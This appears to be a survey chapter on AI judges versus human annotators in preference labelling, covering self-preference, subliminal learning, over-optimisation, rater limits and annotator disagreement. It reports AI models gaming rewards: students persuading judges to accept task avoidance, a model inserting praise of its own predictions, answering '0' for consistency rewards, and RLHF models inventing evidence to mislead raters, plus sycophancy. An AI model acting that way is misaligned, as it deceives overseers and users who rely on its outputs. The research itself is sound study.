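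Both figures can be true because a strong model is seldom the one that is wrong. Suppose the judge's own answer is right in 95 of 100 such pairs, and the judge chooses it every time. In the other five pairs its answer is wrong, but it still chooses that answer 86% of the time, or about four times. Its preference for its own answers is then justified in 95 of 99 cases, even though it misses about four of its five mistakes.

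The 86% may come from judges repeating their own mistakes rather than from favouritism. A model that has solved a problem wrongly will probably accept the same wrong solution from anyone, so hiding the author would not help. But Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they wrote out their reasoning first, and least often when they were built for long reasoning. The judges they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

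Self-preference harms training data most when the judge compares answers from many models, as in UltraFeedback. If the same student model wrote both answers, a preference for one author can't affect which answer the judge picks.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour answers from another model that was trained on the judge's output. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned one copy of a small model, Mistral 7B, on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Gemini then each compared the two fine-tuned copies.

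The leakage score measures how far each judge rates its own student above the average of the two judges' ratings. If GPT-4o picks its student as the winner in 62% of comparisons and Gemini picks that student in 38%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 24% above it. Li and colleagues obtained a similar result. They then varied the link between the judge and the model that produced the training data.

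| Link between the judge and the source of the training data | What the student learned from | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | Answers | 23.6% |
| Source had itself learned from the judge's answers | Answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different models in the same series | Answers | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | Answers | 2.8% |
| Same model | Preference labels | 5.2% |

The last row matters most for annotation. A student trained on a teacher's whole answers copies the teacher's style along with the text, but a preference label gives it none of the teacher's text to copy. In the labels experiment, the student had first learned to answer from human-written examples. A model therefore seems to pass on much less of its style when it chooses between answers than when it writes them, at least on this measure.

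When the researchers paired GPT-4o with Llama 3.3 instead of Gemini, the score was almost exactly zero. Those two judges could still be biased, because the score measures disagreement between judges and can't detect a preference they share.

Style and layout seem to explain much of the leakage. The judges recognised their own students' answers no better than chance, but a small classifier could tell which student had written an answer 82% of the time. In a later test with a newer Gemini model, having another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style cut the score from 17.5% to 9.0%. Mixing in other training data reduces leakage in proportion, but there was no threshold below which it disappeared. The simplest precaution is to test a student with a judge unrelated to its teacher, although many developers don't disclose what their models learned from. Correcting the judge's scores with a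 separate set of examples cut a related measure of bias, based on comparisons that people had labelled, from 17.8 to 7.3.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can learn a trait from a teacher model's data even when, unlike with style, the data shows no apparent sign of it. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers tell the teacher in a prompt that it loves cats, ask it to continue lists of numbers, and remove everything except the numbers from its output. A student fine-tuned on these numbers becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

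The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues trained students with LoRA, a method that adjusts a small add-on to the model instead of all its parameters. With the best add-on size, training raised the share of answers in which a Qwen model named wolves from 9% to 50%. The figure was only 13% when the researchers left out the standard system prompt that had accompanied the training examples. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. But Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so it is hard to say how far the explanation extends.

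A preference label carries far less information than a list of numbers, but it may be enough to pass on a judge's hidden preference. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had a neutral student model write five lists of numbers for each prompt. A copy of the same model acted as judge, and they calculated how much the probability it gave each list rose when it was prompted to love a certain animal. The list with the largest increase became the preferred answer and the one with the smallest became the rejected answer. Training on these pairs moved the student towards the judge's animal, and training on the reversed pairs moved it away. The effect was fairly clear for cats and lions but weak for pandas. Unlike ordinary judging, however, this method subtracts a neutral judge's scores, which removes nearly everything except the hidden preference.

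In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had student models write invented words or numbers. The reward was how probable the text was according to a judge with a favourite animal, with no part of that score removed. They tried 48 combinations of student, judge, type of text and pair of animals, and found a statistically reliable transfer of the judge's preference in 17. To illustrate the scale, they describe an effect that changes the relative probability of two animals' names by about 7%. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family.

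Choosing a teacher from a different model family may not always prevent a student from picking up the teacher's traits through generated text. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), a Qwen teacher was given a prompt saying that it was GPT. A Gemma student trained on 100,000 of the teacher's outputs, with GPT and all similar names removed, then ranked GPT first among its possible identities. Animal preferences also transferred between families, but more weakly.

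For someone buying preference labels today, these hidden traits are probably a smaller problem than a judge model's visible bias toward padded answers, but they are harder to rule out because reading the data would not reveal them.

### Over-optimisation

The problems above can all be present in the labels before training begins, but over-optimisation develops during training, as the student's answers change to suit the errors in the score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the stage at which raising the score used in training lowers true quality.

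Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how overoptimization develops. Asking people to judge thousands of answers at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then selected answers that the small models scored highly, or trained a model to produce such answers, and scored the results with the large model. At first both scores rose, but later the large model's score fell while the small model's score kept rising.

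The simplest form of optimisation is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues found that the true score then follows

R = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones (the square root of a quantity called KL divergence), α is the initial rate of improvement, and β describes how quickly errors in the score eat into it. The slope is α − 2βd, so the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak comes at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Reinforcement learning follows a similar curve, R = d(α − β log d).

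Larger reward models and more labels raised the peak. A penalty for moving away from the starting model had only the same effect as stopping training sooner, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. The large reward model stood in for people, so the results apply to ordinary RLHF too. Any fixed score learned from a limited number of labels contains errors that training can exploit. A judge's systematic errors may be especially easy to exploit, because the same trick works on many prompts.

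A better judge helps, as Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small Qwen model to answer medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B checking its answers against a rubric. Every 25 training steps, they measured what share of the criteria the judge newly marked as met were unanimously rejected by a panel of three leading models. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion. On a separate medical test, the model trained with the weaker judge did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

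Even the stronger judge could not make up for gaps in the rubric. When leading models used the rubric, they preferred the student's answers from after training, but without it they preferred the earlier ones. The student had become more thorough but less accurate and less concise. The panel was also made up of models, so any errors they shared with the training judge would not have counted as exploitation.

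### Model collapse

The best-known worry about circularity concerns text rather than labels. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models degrade when each generation learns from text written by the previous one. In Lambert's summary of the argument, rare facts and styles disappear first, and small mistakes build up with each generation.

Rare things disappear first because a sample can miss them. Suppose an expression appears in one text in 1,000, and a model writes 1,000 texts for its successor to learn from. The chance that none of them contains the expression is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or 37%. In that case, a successor trained only on those texts can't learn the expression or pass it on. Common expressions are almost never lost this way, so each generation is a little more uniform than the last.

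The argument assumes that developers throw the original texts away. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that models do not collapse if developers keep the real data and add the generated data to it. The expression in the example then stays in the training data, though its share may shrink. Lambert now calls model collapse "an outdated worry" and thinks it happens mostly when a single model trains repeatedly on its own unfiltered output. Developers avoid it by mixing in human data, using several different teacher models, removing duplicates and filtering for quality. The leading models now depend on synthetic data and have kept improving, which supports this view.

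These safeguards prevent a general loss of quality and variety, but they don't necessarily remove bias. Several teacher models can share an error, and a judge model that filters the data keeps examples that match its own preferences. Filtering also didn't stop the number lists from passing on a preference for cats. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed a similar preference, for owls, through ten generations of filtered number lists, and the title suggests that the preference faded slowly.

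Preference labels add no text to the training data, so they can't cause collapse in quite the same way. But they can still make a model's answers more uniform by rewarding the same kind of answer every time.

### How a model's judgements can add something

In the most circular arrangement, a model labels its own answers. A developer has it answer each mathematics problem 16 times, treats the most common answer as correct, and rewards the attempts that gave it. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment in which this kind of training raised the accuracy of a model's majority answers from 66.4% to 85.2%, even though the labels contained nothing the model hadn't already produced.

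Their explanation is that training on one problem helps the model with others. On the five models they tested, training on majority answers pushed the parameters in almost the same direction as training on known answers. The majority was often wrong, but its errors differed from problem to problem, while the correct answers had something in common. In one batch, the majority was wrong on 76 problems, yet the combined update made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. Training on known answers still gave better results in the end.

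Rewarding a model when its answers agree fails once its errors stop being independent. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model that learned to answer "0" to science problems regardless of their content, sometimes after working out the right answer. All its attempts agreed, so it received the full reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports the same collapse in mathematics, and makes training more stable by taking the labels for each question from answers to a rephrased version. This makes it harder to earn a reward just by being consistent, but *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that agreement never independently guarantees that an answer is correct.

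A separate judge can contribute more if judging an answer is easier than producing one, as it often is for people. For models, this advantage seems limited on problems with a definite answer. Chen and colleagues found that how well a model judged answers correlated strongly with how well it solved the problems itself (0.71 to 0.90). The judge is therefore least reliable on the problems it can't solve, where a student model has the most to learn.

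Developers can also spend more computation on judging than on answering. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate the scores of GPT-OSS-120B. Some judges gave a score immediately and others reasoned first. The two kinds matched GPT-OSS-120B's scores about equally well on a fixed set of answers. However, models trained with the immediate judges soon showed the usual over-optimisation, as their own judge's scores rose while GPT-OSS-120B's fell. Models trained with the reasoning judges scored highly with both.

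When the researchers read those high-scoring answers, they found that the students had learned to avoid the task and persuade the judge that this was the right response. A person reading a few of the answers would have noticed this at once. The same strategy worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On a public creative writing test judged by GPT-4.1, a student with only 8 billion parameters beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, so a judge from another company might have been harder to fool.

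The most dependable way to improve the loop is to bring in outside facts, such as the result of running a program or the contents of a source. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions. The model learned to raise its score by inserting praise for its own predictions. The developers then based part of the reward on a fixed rule that checked details with a definite right value, where praise couldn't raise the score. Such a rule depends on the quality of the facts it checks and can't check everything, and a judge model still supplied the rest of the reward.

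## Work that people cannot judge without help

A person who reads a few answers can sometimes catch faults that a judge model misses, but only visible ones. An annotator can see at once that a letter to a landlord is rude. If the letter cites a tenancy law, checking that the law exists and supports the claim takes much longer, and an annotator with a hundred letters to compare may not do it. A letter that is more persuasive because it cites an invented law will then win the comparison, and training will make invented laws more common. Hiring more annotators doesn't help if they all skip the same check.

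The best argument against relying on unaided annotators is that some work is too hard for them to judge, and it gets stronger as models' answers become longer and more expert. It holds even when annotators are diligent and honest, and it applies both to comparing answers for training and to judging them for evaluation.

### Confident and agreeable answers

The early evidence comes from models that are now obsolete. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make models answer either authoritatively or cautiously. They compared crowd workers' error marks with their own on a sample of answers, and found that the workers had marked too few factual errors, especially in the authoritative answers. Perceived assertiveness also correlated strongly (0.68) with quality scores, although good answers may simply sound more assertive. First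 impressions seemed to affect judgements of fact too. Workers marked an answer as less accurate when it was shown with the wrong question, despite instructions to judge the facts regardless of the request.

A related worry is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose, though no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

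The researchers also showed crowd workers pairs of replies to a user with a mistaken belief. One reply explained the mistake, and the other argued convincingly that the user was right. The workers, who could not look anything up, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. They weren't the users being flattered, so those who chose the agreeable reply had probably missed the falsehood rather than enjoyed the flattery. A reward model used to train Claude 2 had the same weakness, and rated the agreeable reply above the explained correction 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

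Newer evidence suggests a smaller problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined human choices in three datasets, this time accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. The answers people preferred were only somewhat more validating on average, and the largest differences were often in cases where agreement was appropriate. Flattery is still a practical problem, and OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because of it in April 2025, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. But annotators' choices are probably only part of the cause, since Sharma and colleagues found some sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began.

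### Approval without accuracy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on human approval makes it better or only more convincing. In one task, a model read a story of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write tests and run the code.

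The evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from before or after reinforcement learning. The model's real accuracy barely changed in any of the three set-ups. The table shows how much more often people approved its answers after training, and how often they accepted wrong ones.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
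|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model trained on human ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward model trained on public votes between chatbots | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the model invented more believable evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. Its faulty programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not put in less effort.

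The experiment had a serious flaw, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut each story off after about 480 tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the model had almost no way to learn to answer correctly. The reward model never saw the story, so it had almost no way to reward correct answers. Training could therefore teach the model little except how to persuade.

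When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the three set-ups, though, and did not rerun the human study. Wen and colleagues told them that they had deliberately limited the information, because real raters can't check everything either. But a developer would normally make sure a model could read the text it was answering questions about. The problem was milder in the programming task, where about a third of the prompts were cut short.

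The replication therefore undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but not the study's findings about the raters. Even when the models had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, raters accepted 41–47% of the wrong story answers and 30% of the wrong programs. The time limit partly explains this, since nobody can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes. The correct answers to the story questions came from other people who had no time limit, so a developer could fix many such errors by paying for more time. More time helps less when the annotator lacks the knowledge to find the error.

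### Critiques as help for raters

A model can help by pointing out possible errors and leaving the decision to the rater. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI's researchers trained to write critiques of code. Training it in the usual way, with people choosing the better of two critiques, would have raised the original problem again, because someone who can't find a bug may not be able to tell a correct critique from a plausible one.

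The researchers therefore paid contractors to plant bugs. A contractor edited a subtle bug into a program that ChatGPT had written, then described the bug as if they had found it in a code review. To make sure the bug was hard to spot, they checked that an existing critic model missed it in at least one of three attempts. The contractor then rated several critiques of the altered program. Because they knew where the bug was, they could easily see which critiques had found it. They also rated whether each critique missed other serious problems, complained about trivial ones or described problems that didn't exist, and gave it an overall rating. The researchers used the overall ratings to train CriticGPT by RLHF.

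For comparison, contractors from the group that helped train ChatGPT also wrote critiques. They typically had five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each program and could run the code. Both CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than the contractors did.

The researchers also tested real errors that an annotator had already noticed in ChatGPT's code. Raters saw four critiques of each program without knowing who had written them. Compared with an unaided person's critique, they preferred CriticGPT's 62.8% of the time and one by a team of a person and CriticGPT 60.4% of the time. The teams wrote more thorough critiques than people alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's. CriticGPT raised more trivial or invented problems than people did, and the teams fell in between. The contractors in the teams mainly helped by removing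 these false alarms. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added new ones.

Critiques also revealed errors in finished training data. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that an annotator had rated "flawless", most of them unrelated to code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person read the answer and the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second annotators gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Some of that difference arises because CriticGPT selected which answers were rechecked, but identifying answers worth rechecking is also useful.

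Critiques did not significantly help on the hardest problems McAleese and colleagues tried. They gave contractors two solutions to a difficult competition problem, only one of which worked, and 20 minutes to pick the working one without running the code. They suspect that the critic had too little computing power, because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a working solution and the critic had only one attempt to find the bug. They also did not train an assistant on labels made with CriticGPT's help, which would have been the real test. They point out that a critic could replace some human biases with consistent new ones, and consistent errors do the most damage in training.

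### When a person improves on a model's verdict

Suppose a model and a person each check the same 100 claims and mark them true or false. The model is right about 80 and the person about 70. They are both right about 60, only the model is right about 20, only the person is right about 10, and both are wrong about the other 10. They disagree on 30 claims, and the team's accuracy depends on whose answer it uses for those:

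team accuracy = model's accuracy + model errors corrected − correct verdicts overturned.

| How the team settles the 30 disagreements | Model errors corrected (of 10) | Correct verdicts overturned (of 20) | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses the model's answer | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Always uses the person's answer | 10 | 20 | 70% |
| Tosses a coin | 5 | 10 | 75% |
| Uses the person's answer only when they have good evidence | 8 | 3 | 85% |
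| Always knows who is right | 10 | 0 | 90% |

A person who is less accurate than the model can still improve its results, as the fourth row shows, but only if the person is right about some claims that the model gets wrong and the team can tell which ones. If the team can't tell, as in the coin-tossing row, it does worse than the model alone. On true-or-false questions, a team is more accurate than the model alone only if more than half of its changes to the model's answers are correct.

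Help that makes a person more accurate can also make them less useful if they catch fewer of the model's errors. Suppose a model judges 80 of 100 claims correctly, and a person working alone judges 70 correctly, including 10 that the model gets wrong. A team that always knew which of them was right would score 90%. If the person sees the model's verdicts first, they might improve to 78 correct claims but catch only 4 of the model's errors. The same team would then score 84%.

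### Tests with real raters

Both conditions held in an experiment at Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had a model and crowd workers check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers for factual accuracy. The model searched the web and rated each sentence 50 times. Its most common rating counted as its answer, and the share of ratings that matched it counted as its confidence. The model judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote among the crowd workers.

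On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, however, the model was right only 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. Using people's answers for those sentences raises overall accuracy by

(280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 points,

which gives 89.3%. The gain is modest, but people had to check only about one sentence in seven.

The researchers then tried nine ways of showing people the model's work. Only one, which showed search results and quoted evidence without the model's reasoning or verdict, significantly improved accuracy on the difficult sentences. This evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the model's verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped more when the model was right but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong, much as suggested labels anchor annotators. Bonuses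 may not prevent this, because *Bias in the Loop* found that rewarding the best performers made little difference to how well people checked suggested labels.

With evidence to help the human raters, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy. By a later round the raters had improved, and individuals working alone were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. The evidence no longer helped them, and the version that included the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were alone.

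Tests on more varied tasks have been less encouraging. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared crowd workers with GPT-5-mini on long documents, fact-checking, specialist knowledge and detecting deception. A majority vote of the workers was right 49.9% of the time and the model 68.9%. Combining their answers by confidence raised accuracy only to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence gave little indication of which ones. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, people scored 44.3% and the model 68.2%. Experts might have added more than these workers, who were not specialists, but a larger model might also have done better than GPT-5-mini.

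Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found more room for improvement from combining human and model judgments, but no reliable way to achieve it. Their 3,957 questions included whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous and whether a model was lying. A majority vote of three people was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of questions, people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so always choosing the right answer when they disagreed would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. The researchers chose tasks that models found hard, which makes this potential gain larger than it would be on routine work. People also complemented Sonnet better than Google's Gemini did, as one would expect if judge models share errors.

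The researchers tested 260 combinations of task, model, type of help and measure of confidence. For each one, they used the rule for choosing between the person and the model that scored best on the test questions. The result was still 0.3 points worse on average than using only the better of the two. Confidence was too weak a guide to which answers were right. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, the right one had the higher stated confidence about 73% of the time. Agreement among the human raters was even less informative, at 64%.

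Help from the model made people's answers more like its own. When raters saw three possible answers from Sonnet, with reasons, their overall accuracy hardly changed (62.5% to 61.7%), but on the questions that Sonnet got wrong by itself, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The comparison doesn't prove that the help caused the whole drop, and on some tasks Sonnet could search the web when working alone but not when assisting. Still, the raters clearly found it hard to resist a bad suggestion. On a test of detecting lies, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time, even though the list was in random order. Shi and colleagues suggest showing raters evidence instead of verdicts, or asking for their own judgement first.

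### Checking the judge

In all these experiments, the researchers could tell whether a person, a model or a team had made a mistake because somebody already knew the right answer. That answer came from readers with unlimited time, a contractor who had planted the bug, more careful fact-checkers or an existing answer key.

Some of the work that developers most want to train models to do has no known correct answer to check against. If people can't tell whether a long legal analysis is correct, they may also be unable to tell whether a judge model has assessed it correctly. A developer can still measure how often the judge agrees with experts, but high agreement could mean either that both are right or that both missed the same error, such as an invented law. When they disagree, the developer doesn't know which of them to correct. A second model used to check the judge would need to be checked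 in the same way.

Shi and colleagues think the solution may be for models to supply evidence, tests or smaller questions that people can check, even when those people could not have produced the whole answer themselves. This relies on the old assumption that checking an answer is easier than producing one, and it works only for tasks that divide into checkable parts. Xu and colleagues found that dividing questions into parts helped people with reading and fact-checking but not with detecting deception, perhaps because the parts dealt with the content of a conversation rather than the speaker's honesty.

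People can also plant errors themselves, so that they know where those errors are and don't have to find others. A developer could plant mistakes in a hundred legal analyses and count how many the judge catches. But people can plant only the kinds of mistake they think of, and a judge trained on planted mistakes may specialise in those kinds. Before the researchers added a search for more thorough critiques, CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

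## Differing preferences, users' own knowledge and the right to decide

When a contractor plants a bug in a program, a judge model either finds it or misses it. Choosing between a firm letter to a landlord and a friendly one has no single right answer, and two sensible people may choose differently. Developers may therefore have reason to keep paying annotators even for jobs on which a judge model is at least as accurate, because people also know what they want and may have a right to decide some questions.

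### What a label is for

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto distinguishes three roles for annotators. In the extension role, they apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to look at. In the evidence role, they report on something independent of the designers, either a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is right, or a community's views, such as whether most people would find a word offensive. In the authority role, they act as representatives of the public and decide how the model should behave, and the developer has a reason to comply even if it disagrees.

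Each role calls for different annotators and different checks.

| Role | Whom to choose | How to check the labels | What to do when annotators disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Compare them with the designers' own labels, or measure agreement between annotators | Treat it as noise and take the majority |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Measure agreement between annotators | Usually take the majority |
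| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Avoid both checks, since a divided community should produce divided labels | Record the share on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Avoid both checks, for a similar reason | Use a fair procedure, often majority rule |

OpenAI mostly used the InstructGPT annotators to extend its own judgement. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and it counted against applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. In an early RLHF project at Anthropic, the researchers instead "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit", and Coyne classes such judgements as evidence. Many instructions leave the annotator's role unclear. An annotator told to check that answers are "helpful, truthful,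 and harmless" can't tell whether to apply the company's standard, the public's or their own. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why annotators often disagree.

A judge model can fill the extension role well because the designers can compare a sample of its verdicts with their own. Its verdicts on factual questions are useful evidence to the extent that they are right, but a second or third judge adds less because models share errors. A judge can only predict a community's views, and somebody has to ask the community to find out whether the prediction is correct.

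No judge model can fill the authority role, however accurate it is, because this authority comes from who people are. A model that predicted every vote of a citizens' panel would have no more right to decide than an accurate opinion poll has to replace an election. Very few paid annotators have this authority either. Coyne argues that it requires a representative group and a developer that has agreed to let that group decide.

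### Separating mistakes from real differences

When annotators disagree, developers commonly keep the majority label. This makes labels more accurate if the disagreements are mistakes, but it discards the minority's preference if they are differences in taste. If 70% of users prefer short letters and 30% long ones, a random panel of five will favor the short letter on 84% of pairs, and a panel of 25 on 98%. Paying for more annotators per pair therefore makes the labels more uniform, even though users are just as divided.

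In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had labelled each pair of answers. They counted a pair as divergent if the annotators chose different answers and at least one of them had a strong preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in the first dataset and 24% in the second were divergent. They then read samples of the divergent pairs and noted the likely causes, of which a pair could have several. Length was a factor in 38% of the sampled pairs from the first dataset and 44% from the second, formatting in 20% and 32%, and an ambiguous request in 20% and 22%. In one pair, both answers discussed whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, but one took 356 words and the other 53, and it is hard to call either choice a mistake.

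Errors were a factor in only 14% and 24% of cases, but this category covers faults in the answers, such as invented facts. Reading the answers can't reveal careless labelling, which shows up only when the same person judges the same thing twice.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, where one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. The scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of these cases. One annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers call this a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no real view. Another annotator scored a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 one time and 54 another. That person may have had two real reactions, since the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

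The researchers found 44 cases in which the score for identical text changed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, four as failures of the rating process, such as not reading carefully, and one as a genuine but unsettled view. These shares do not show how many labels overall reflect no real opinion, because the sample is tiny and includes only people who changed their scores.

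Inconsistent ratings can also shift the overall result. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, the more consistent half of annotators gave scores about 13 points higher on average. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts aren't necessarily better, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent whatever they think. Ghafouri and colleagues did not establish whether the filtering produces a better reward model. They also accept that when one answer is clearly better than the other, people's choices probably reflect stable preferences.

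Some disagreement comes from how developers ask the question. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people on a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of answers, both by scoring each answer alone and by comparing the two. An annotator's comparison matched the preference implied by their own scores 60% of the time, and two annotators' comparisons of the same pair matched each other 59% of the time. Changing the format therefore altered choices about as much as changing the annotator did. Only about a quarter of the items that caused strong disagreement in one format also did so in the other.

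A developer can distinguish preferences from random choices by showing some pairs to the same person again, with the order or wording changed. Someone who keeps choosing the shorter letter, for example, prefers short letters. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) similarly distinguishes random disagreement from disagreement that follows a pattern, since a model can learn only from the pattern. But repetition won't reveal that one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, because both may choose consistently. To find that out, the developer has to ask them what they meant or examine how different groups respond.

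### How judge models treat disputed answers

When people disagree about which response is better, a good model judge would often call a tie. *Diverging Preferences* tested a widely used set of judging instructions and found that, in the first dataset, the judge named a winner in 73.8% of the pairs on which people disagreed and 73.1% of the pairs on which they agreed. In the second dataset, the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%. Whether the judge named a winner was therefore little guide to whether people agreed.

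The judge also tended to favor compliance over refusal. When people disagreed about which of the two was the better response to a request, the judge chose the answer that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. The pattern was similar in the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a public test scored by a judge model. In the 21 cases where the dispute was about whether to comply, the judge always preferred compliance. In six others, one model had asked the user what they meant, and it lost five times. A developer who trained a model on such judgments would teach it to comply rather than refuse, and to guess rather than ask, without anyone having decided that it should.

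In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured the spread of human opinion much more precisely. They chose 50 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. For each request, they collected ratings of 15 single answers and comparisons of 10 pairs, with 25 people judging each item, for a total of 31,250 annotations. They then compared people's average ratings with scores from 56 language models, six leading reward models and four judge models, including GPT-4o. All three kinds of model tracked the human average less well on answers that people disagreed about and on answers of similar quality.

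Some of this decline would occur even with a perfect judge. If individual ratings differ by about 0.5 points, the average of 25 has a margin of error of roughly 0.1. If they differ by 1.5 points, it is roughly 0.3, so the average the judge is compared against is less certain. There is also less difference to detect between answers of similar quality. A judge could do badly on disputed answers and still track the average better than any single annotator does. A more serious problem for training is that reward models gave clearly different scores to answers that people, taken together, liked about equally. A model trained on those scores will learn to produce only the higher-scoring one.

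### What users know about their own requests

Someone who asks for a letter to their landlord may know that two polite letters have already gone unanswered, which neither an annotator nor a model judge can see. Users often reveal such facts when they complain about an answer. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, September 2026) tested how useful these complaints are. Two models each rewrote 1,000 answers that users had objected to in real conversations, once with the objection and once without it. Seeing the objection raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

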